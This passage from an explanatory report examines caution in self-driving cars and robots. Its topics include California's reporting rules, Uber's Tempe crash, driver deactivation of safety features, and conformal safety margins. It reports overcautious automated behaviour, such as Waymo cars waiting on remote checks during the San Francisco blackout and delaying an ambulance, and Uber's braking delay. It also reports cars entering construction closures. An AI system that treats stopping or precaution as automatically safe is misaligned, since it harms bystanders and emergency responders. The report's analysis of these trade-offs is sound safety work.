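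The software's caution also affects the number of disengagements. If engineers set the car to hand over control more readily, disengagements go up even if the car drives no worse. The blocked sensors in Apple's 2023 report were a sensible reason to hand over control, but a car that kept driving would have recorded fewer disengagements.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the change because they found the reports burdensome, but the DMV's criticism is right, because a raw count gives a test driver's lunch break the same weight as a narrowly avoided collision.

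A yearly total of disengagements can also hide cases in which the disengagement itself caused the harm. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to an account quoted in the California State Assembly paper, a diagnostic check could mistake a tiny rounding error for a sign that the car had lost track of its location. The automated system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The crash is a clear example of precaution harm because the shutdown was a protective measure against a fault that didn't matter.

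Disengagements are more useful as evidence if somebody works out what would have happened without them. Waymo did this for its 2020 study by simulating how each encounter would have continued if the test driver hadn't taken over. The simulations help separate takeovers that probably prevented a collision from those that were probably only precautions. The results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and Waymo runs the simulations itself.

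### What companies must report now

The new California rules replace disengagement reports with several more specific ones. Companies have to report their total mileage, which should eventually allow comparisons like the IIHS study for operators other than Waymo. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers, but they do have to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably.

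Another report covers immobilised cars. A driverless car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The company must report the speed limit, the number of minutes before a human moved the car, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. A car that stalls for ten minutes and then drives on by itself isn't covered. According to the Assembly paper, the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have counted.

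The rules on hard braking are the most relevant to rear-end crashes. A company must report an event if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. The report must include the place, the type of object the software identified as the reason for braking, and how much speed the car lost.

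These thresholds pick out braking that could cause a crash, as in the earlier example of two cars 15 metres apart. Knowing what object the vehicle supposedly braked for should also help investigators find false detections, if they can compare it with what was really there.

But the rule doesn't cover many of the roads where the problem has arisen. In the IIHS study, 36 of Cruise's 41 reportable driverless crashes and 31 of Waymo's 64 happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. According to the Assembly paper, the braking reports also apply only to vehicles with a testing permit, while the reports on mileage, immobilised cars and system failures cover commercial fleets too. The cars that drive the most miles among the public therefore don't have to report hard braking.

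### Separating caution from everything else

We couldn't tell from a crash rate alone, even a perfectly measured one, whether caution makes an automated car more likely to be hit. Suppose a car keeps a long distance from the vehicle in front, so it can slow down gently, and this prevents 60 percent of the crashes from behind that a human driver would have. Suppose it also brakes for hazards that don't exist, which adds crashes equal to 20 percent of the human total. Its rate would be 60 percent of the human one, the same as Waymo's in the IIHS study, but a third of its crashes would come from needless braking.

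To measure the effect of caution, a company would have to compare versions of its software that differ only in their safety margins. Real updates usually change several things at once, as Cruise's did. Traffic and weather also change from month to month. A better test would assign the old and new margins at random to cars in the same city over the same weeks. Waymo's published figures can't be used to compare versions because they combine all of them.

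Crashes alone are too rare for such a test. Other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars in 0.26 reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, each version would have to drive about 180 million miles for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent drop, and about 1.4 billion miles for the same chance of detecting a 20 percent drop.

Hard braking is common enough to study much sooner. If hard-braking events were about 760 times as common as the crashes, as they were at Cruise, researchers could detect a 50% drop in hard braking within about 250,000 miles per version. But they would need more detail about each event than California requires, including the distance and speed of the vehicle behind, to judge the danger, and whether the car would have hit anything if it had driven on, to judge whether the braking was needless. Companies with full sensor recordings could supply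 both.

They would also have to count how often each version hits, or nearly hits, someone in front. An engineer can eliminate hard braking by removing the car's ability to brake hard, and researchers who looked only at the traffic behind would count this as a success.

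## Is stopping the safe choice when the system is unsure?

Braking too hard endangers the driver behind for a few seconds. A car that stops because its software can't find a way to continue may stay in the road much longer. How safe that is depends on where it stops, how long it stays there and how many other cars stop at the same time.

Engineers call the goal of such a stop the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A driverless car must be able to reach this condition without human help, for example after one of its computers fails.

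Stopping is the usual fallback because even a faulty system can often do it. A self-driving car needs working brakes to stop, but it doesn't need to predict what everyone around it will do over the next ten seconds. A stationary car also adds no speed of its own to a collision, and stopping gives people time to help. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do.

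### Which stopping places count?

Under J3016, the car may stop in its current path or move out of the lane first, and the better choice depends on the setting. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault pulling onto the hard shoulder of a motorway. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged laser scanner might instead stop immediately.

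The definition of a minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash, so a car can meet it while blocking an ambulance. It also sets no minimum standard for where the car stops. If any stop a car can manage counts, a car designed to stop only in its own lane will always meet the definition.

In a 2022 essay for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed separating the stop a car can achieve from the stop people should expect of it. The expected stop would depend on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the limits of the automated driving system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. If hitting a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but Smith would still count it as a failure of the driving system. Smith concedes that the line between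 the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving has a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the regulation doesn't require companies to report when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and doesn't define an unsafe place.

### The San Francisco blackout

The invented example of a dark junction in the section on worst-case plans was based on a real power cut. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

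Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. This caused no notable problems until about 5 pm, when the number of requests rose far above normal. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

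Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages. After the blackout, it promised to make the cars more decisive.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. This is a count of stops, though some accounts, including one by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describe it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says such stops can have many causes besides dark signals, including another stationary vehicle in front. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, at least three quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop that long.

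Waiting can seem sensible to a passenger. For *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) interviewed a man whose car had stopped at a busy, dark junction with many people crossing. He couldn't get through to customer support and walked the rest of the way, but still thought it was "better safe than sorry".

Whether the checks were worth having depends on how often a remote worker stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing. Waymo gives no figure for this in either account, so the public can't compare the crashes the checks prevented with the harm the waiting caused.

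The cause of the cars' long waits also took time to establish. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that they had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blames the backlog of requests. That fits Koopman's early view that the software had not failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure".

Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of help requests may have made the delays worse. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the first car to ask for help is stuck behind the last, answering requests in the order they came in doesn't free either car quickly.

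### Doubts that arrive together

A backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each take half a minute to answer a car's request, so together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

This example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new requests, so they would slow down as more cars got stuck. In a fleet of 829 cars where each moving car keeps asking for help at the original rate, about 245 would be waiting after 30 minutes, and the last would wait about six minutes. But stalled cars can also block other cars, which then ask for help too.

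The same 20 workers could easily handle an ordinary day. If requests averaged 20 a minute and cars made them independently, more than 40 would arrive in the same minute only about once a month. In a blackout, many cars ask for help at once because the whole fleet encounters dark traffic signals together. An engineer who tested cars one at a time would see only short delays and could easily conclude that asking for help has almost no downside.

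When the workers are near capacity, a little extra caution can add a lot of waiting. If the cars in the first example asked 50 percent more often, 90 requests would arrive each minute, and the queue would grow by 50 cars a minute instead of 20. If the cars asked a third less often, the workers could just about keep up.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. Cars in that region no longer need to send such requests, according to a Waymo manager cited in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

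This should prevent the same backlog, but events other than blackouts can also affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED.

### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

During the blackout, stalled Waymos also delayed help for people who had nothing to do with them. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, describes three cases from fire department records.

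A Waymo was blocking traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get in. Another Waymo blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. The city had warned robotaxi companies to avoid that area, but 21 minutes after the first warning, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

In the third case, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't report what happened to the patient.

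The hotline also had a backlog. Dispatchers called it 31 times that day, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's 911 operators were receiving about 40 percent more calls than usual. In an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

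SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended its service, because cancelling new trips doesn't move a car already stuck.

The city warns that it keeps these records to run its services, not to study automated vehicles. Busy staff probably left many incidents out. The effect of the stalled cars is also hard to separate from that of the blackout, which would have slowed ambulances even without robotaxis.

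Waymo's representative told the commission in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company said in its written reply that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo took "full responsibility" for gaps in communication. But SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

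"Small number" is fair as a share of 1,593 stops, but a delayed ambulance can do more harm than hundreds of stops that only hold up traffic. The average length of a stop is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

California's new rules address first responders' time on hold by requiring a response to their calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also use electronic orders to keep automated vehicles out of an area.

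Someone still has to move a stuck car, and firefighters can drive it away only if it has human controls. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that vehicles without them would need towing and could therefore cause much longer blockages.

A San Francisco supervisor has also proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). A fine would give companies a financial reason to consider harm to people outside their cars.

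### How dangerous is a stalled car to other traffic?

When NHTSA investigated hard braking by Cruise's cars, it found that none of the stalls it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. It concluded that the risk from a stalled car depended heavily on where the car was and how visible it was, including whether its hazard lights came on automatically.

This suggests that a clearly visible car stopped on a slow city street usually poses little danger to the traffic around it. But NHTSA's summary doesn't give the number of incidents it reviewed. If there were 300, finding no crashes would still be consistent with a crash rate of about 1 in 100. A count of crashes also wouldn't include a patient harmed by a late ambulance.

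The result may not apply to faster roads either. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 109 metres from 108 km/h. On a motorway, the driver therefore has to notice the stationary car from more than four times as far away.

By July 2026, NHTSA was more worried about driverless cars interfering with first responders. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of such interference and calls on companies to fix it immediately. Its examples include cars that blocked ambulances, but also cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Stopping earlier might have prevented some of those incidents, so making cars less cautious everywhere would be the wrong remedy.

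### When moving out of the way is worse

A stopped car can block an ambulance, but moving it out of the traffic lane can also be dangerous, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but hit her too. It stopped with her underneath it, then tried to pull over while she was still there.

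California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In its suspension order, the department found that the car had moved about 20 feet (6 metres) with the pedestrian underneath and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again. It said this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

Cruise explained in its November 2023 recall report that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash.

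Pulling over was a precaution, but staying still would have been safer for the pedestrian. A rule that always ranked the roadside above the traffic lane as a place to stop would have favoured the wrong choice, because it leaves out the danger of getting there.

The threshold rule for braking also applies to this decision. Suppose that after a collision there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody is under the car, and that dragging them would cause 100 units of harm. Pulling over then causes 0.1 units of harm on average. If waiting in the lane of a slow street leads to a rear-end crash one time in 500, and such a crash causes 5 units of harm, waiting causes 0.01 units on average, so the car should stay where it is.

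On a motorway at night, waiting might lead to a crash one time in 20. If the crash caused 50 units of harm, waiting would cause 2.5 units on average, and pulling over would be better unless the chance that somebody was under the car exceeded 2.5 percent. To make that comparison, the car has to recognise what kind of collision it has been in, and Cruise's software had got that wrong.

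## What happens when engineers or users cut false alarms?

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo promised to make its cars more decisive. Many engineers have faced similar pressure to make a cautious system act less often, and many drivers have switched a warning off. Such changes can weaken protection against real dangers.

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because hazards are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 99 percent of hazards but also raises the alarm in 1 percent of harmless scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are correct.

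Such an alarm can still be worth acting on. In the invented example from the section on the decision rule, braking reduced total harm whenever the chance of a hazard was above 0.56 percent. But engineers can usually raise the detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes it miss more hazards. The table shows three invented threshold settings over the same million scenes.

| Setting | Hazards caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
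|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Moderate | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Insensitive | 60 | 100 | 38% |

Switching from sensitive to moderate removes about 9,000 alarms, of which 9, or 0.1 percent, warned of real hazards. That is below the break-even point, so the change reduces total harm even though the detector misses ten hazards instead of one. Switching from moderate to insensitive removes another 930 alarms, but 30 of them, or about 3 percent, warned of real hazards, so total harm goes up. A driver would probably welcome both changes, because each makes the remaining alarms more believable.

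Engineers can also make the system check again before it acts. If the detector's errors on two successive checks were independent, requiring both to detect a hazard would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent and still catch 98 percent of hazards. In practice, a shadow that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another a moment later. The car also keeps moving while the system checks again, covering 20 metres in a second at 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber had built a one-second delay of this kind into its test cars by early 2018.

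### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator at the wheel when it hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

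| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
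| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It could predict that somebody would cross outside a marked crossing only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. These errors used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds available.

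Uber's rules for emergencies then kept the car from braking hard. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

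If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber had some reason to worry about the traffic behind its cars. In the 18 months before the crash, its self-driving test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. However, the NTSB doesn't say that needless braking caused any of them.

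The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph (28 km/h), a far more survivable speed. But under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The rule against braking hard for an unavoidable collision would also still have applied without the delay. Removing the delay alone would therefore have done little more than sound the alert a second earlier.

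### Was the factory braking system off because of false alarms?

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary report, reported that Uber did this to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", which may reflect a worry about false alarms.

The final report gives two technical reasons why Uber disabled the Volvo's factory system. The Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. Conflicting brake commands could make a car behave erratically, so the two accounts are compatible. But the final report doesn't support the claim that Uber disabled the factory system because of its false alarms.

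Losing that system probably mattered a lot. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicle risk for insurers, recreated the crash with a dummy on a test track, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

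### How much of the blame belongs to the delay?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

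The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

False-alarm suppression doesn't appear by name in that list. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this rule made testing on public roads riskier. The report therefore supports the claim that the emergency rules removed a last chance to make the crash less severe, but not that they were its main cause.

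Uber's rules also relied on the operator to step in during the delay, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of operators. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails, which makes an operator on a familiar route with few problems a poor substitute for automatic braking.

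After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay. It also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let braking build up four times as fast. It changed its own radar frequency so that it could keep the Volvo system on without interference. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards.

This suggests that the old rules may have been unnecessary, but the test was easy. The cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and Uber had also improved how the software tracked people. Better tracking can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards, which no delay could do. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

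### How many drivers switch safety features off?

Drivers can't adjust most of these rules, but they can often switch the whole feature off. In January 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners, and 54 percent said they turned off at least one of five safety features at least some of the time. The figure was 34 percent for emergency braking and 42 percent for lane-keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane.

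Other surveys give lower figures for emergency braking. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) reports that 21 percent of drivers in a British survey, paid for by a car dealership group, had disabled the feature. CarExpert puts the Australian figure at 16 percent. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56 percent of the more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed turned off lane-keeping.

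Researchers who checked actual cars found far fewer systems switched off. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) covers nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for servicing. Front crash prevention (collision warning or emergency braking) was on in 96 percent of them.

The inspections are a better guide than the surveys to how much protection people lose, at least in the US, but a worse guide to how annoyed drivers are. Someone who turns emergency braking off once a month counts as a "yes" in the Which? survey, but inspectors would usually find it on. Some cars also switch features back on every time they start, and drivers of many newer American cars can't disable front crash prevention at all.

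Annoyance is a common reason drivers switch safety features off, though false alarms are only one source of it. Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research* found that one in five Australian drivers had disabled safety features, and 69 percent of that group called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive. In the Which? survey, half of those who turned off lane-keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. But most people who turned off speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit, said they didn't need it.

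Speed assistance makes many mistakes. *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Doyle, 2026) reports that, in Thatcham's tests, the best car displayed the wrong limit at roughly one in ten places where the limit changed, and the worst at about one in four. Thatcham warns that such errors lead drivers to switch the system off, but its tests did not measure how drivers responded.

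The form of an alert can also affect whether drivers leave it on. In the IIHS inspections, 71 percent of cars with visual-only speed warnings had them on, compared with 14 percent of cars with audible ones. Lane systems were on in 87 percent of cars, up from 51 percent eight years earlier. IIHS attributes the increase partly to alerts that vibrate instead of beeping and partly to off switches hidden in a menu. Carmakers can therefore make a system less irritating without making it respond to fewer hazards.

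Where they do have to choose, the benefit of extra sensitivity can be lost if even a modest share of drivers switch the system off. Suppose an emergency braking system prevents 50 percent of crashes into the vehicle in front, and everyone leaves it on. A more sensitive version would prevent 55 percent if nobody switched it off. If more than about 9 percent of drivers responded by switching it off for good, it would prevent fewer crashes overall than the original.

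There is little sign that emergency braking has reached that point in the US. The 49 percent reduction in such crashes, described in the section on braking, already reflects any protection lost because drivers switched the system off.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

A driver can also leave a warning on but stop responding to it. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains why this is hard to avoid. An earlier alert gives people more time to prepare, but it also leaves more time for the danger to pass, making the alert false and possibly damaging trust in the next one. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, give the example of a system that tells drivers to make way for an approaching ambulance. Because the system relies on the ambulance's predicted route, it will sometimes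 warn drivers whom the ambulance never reaches.

Experiments on whether false alarms reduce people's response to true ones have produced mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision-warning systems that gave more false alarms, and one that suggested drivers may also react more slowly to real dangers. But it cites two others in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In another study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

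Its own experiment didn't find the expected pattern either. Participants ignored both the fairly reliable and the unreliable warning sounds. The unreliable system missed hazards as well as giving false alarms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of false alarms.

The idea that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings is plausible and has some support, but a given increase in false alarms may not produce a predictable drop in response. Simulators may also be a poor place to measure the effect. If only 1 percent of alarms were right, as in the example at the start of this section, a participant would sit through about 100 alarms for each real hazard. In a short session with frequent hazards, people have good reason to stay alert.

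A false warning is less dangerous in itself than false braking. In another simulator study, *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, only about 6 percent of drivers braked for a false warning, while more than two thirds took their foot off the accelerator, a gentle precaution that makes sense when an alarm is probably wrong.

### Robotaxis that were not cautious enough

Robotaxis have recently made the opposite error. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

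California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway service in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

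Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the Route 101 site. This is weak evidence of safety, because a handful of incursions could all end without a crash even if the risk per incursion were high. Road workers are the most exposed to that risk, and they have no say in how the car drives.

Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software over this in December 2025. None of these accounts of the freeway ban links the incidents to more assertive software. In its stated reason, the department described what the cars did but not why. A car could enter a closure because its software accepted more risk, failed to recognise the cones or relied on an outdated map.

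After the blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo promised more decisive cars. That promise can't explain the school bus incidents that led to the recall, because they happened earlier. Waymo could test whether more decisive driving caused the freeway incidents by replaying the sensor recordings through its older, more hesitant software. If that version also drove into the closure, something else would be the cause.

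## How can a designer decide how much caution to add?

A designer can use past prediction errors to estimate how large a safety margin a robot or car needs. The planner also needs a safe action for when the margins leave no free path, and an objective that counts the harm its own precautions cause. It also needs to be tested across a range of settings.

### Setting margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of a safety margin from past prediction errors. Suppose a robot predicted where ten pedestrians would be one second later, and was wrong by these distances, in centimetres and in order of size:

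8, 12, 15, 19, 22, 26, 31, 38, 47, 70

If the next error comes from the same source as ten past errors, it's equally likely to fall in any of eleven places: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. The chance that it's no bigger than the kth smallest is therefore k/11. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that, in general, the chance is k/(n + 1) for n past errors.

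For a hit rate of at least 80 percent, k has to be 9, so the margin is 47 centimetres. For 90 percent, k is 10 and the margin is 70 centimetres. Even the largest of the ten errors gives a hit rate of only 10/11, or 91 percent, so the engineer would need at least 19 errors to reach 95 percent.

The rule works whatever the distribution of the errors, which is a big advantage over multiplying a covariance by an arbitrary number. But its 95 percent guarantee covers only one person at one moment. To cover a whole plan, Huang and colleagues subtract the allowed miss rate from 100 percent once for each person at each time step. With a 5 percent miss rate and five steps, that guarantees 75 percent for one person. For ten people the result is negative, so there is no guarantee. Guaranteeing 95 percent for all ten over the same five steps would take a miss rate of 0.1 percent and at least 999 past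 errors. The real risk of a collision is usually much lower, since a person who steps outside the margin doesn't necessarily step into the robot.

The hit rate is also an average, so a margin can have a high hit rate overall and still fail often when the robot most needs it. For example, a margin could contain 98 percent of errors while a corridor is quiet and 58 percent during the fifth of the day when the corridor is busy, and still average 90 percent.

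An adaptive version adjusts the margin while the robot is moving:

new margin = old margin + γ · (miss − α)

Here α is the allowed miss rate, γ sets the size of each adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With α at 0.1 and γ at 10 centimetres, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each hit narrows it by 1. The margin therefore settles where about one prediction in ten misses. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs three versions of this rule, each with a different γ, and favours whichever has recently done best. In simulation, the margins contained 90 to 92 percent of errors, against a target of 90.

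An adaptive margin grows only after it has failed to cover a person's actual position. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested this type of margin in a simulated crowd that cut across the robot's route, a pattern absent from the robot's training. For predictions a quarter of a second ahead, the target was to cover people's actual positions 90 percent of the time. The margins did so 88 percent of the time after 2.5 seconds, 52 percent after 10 seconds and 91 percent after 20 seconds. They also couldn't always grow enough, because the designers had capped them.

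Li and colleagues' own margins are ellipses that stretch in the directions where predictions have been worst. At the low point, they contained 74 percent of errors instead of 52 percent, and on average they covered 60 percent less floor area. Better information about prediction errors can make a robot both safer and less cautious.

### When the robot changes how people walk

Suppose the engineer recorded those ten errors around a robot that drove straight ahead. With a 47-centimetre margin, the robot now swerves earlier, people react to the swerve, and the old errors no longer reflect how they walk. Recalculating the margin changes the robot's path again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, works out conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. Poor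 visibility or heavier traffic can also change the surroundings, and Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, notes that the usual guarantee then no longer holds.

Huang and colleagues have the robot simulate how people would respond to its current plan, measure the prediction errors in that simulation, and plan again with margins based on those errors. With ten simulated people, these margins contained a person's whole path over the next 1.25 seconds 93 percent of the time. Fixed margins, based on a simulation with no robot in it, did so 85 percent of the time. Yet the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs with the new margins and 99 of 100 with the fixed ones, so there's no sign that better calibration made it safer. The robot's internal simulation also used the same walking rule as the simulated people in the test, and real people won't follow that rule.

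The behavior of the people a robot trains with can greatly affect how often it hits someone. Yao and colleagues trained a robot among simulated people who made way for it, and it hit somebody in half of its runs among people who didn't. A robot trained among people who ignored it had collisions in 3 percent of runs when people didn't make way and 0.1 percent when they did.

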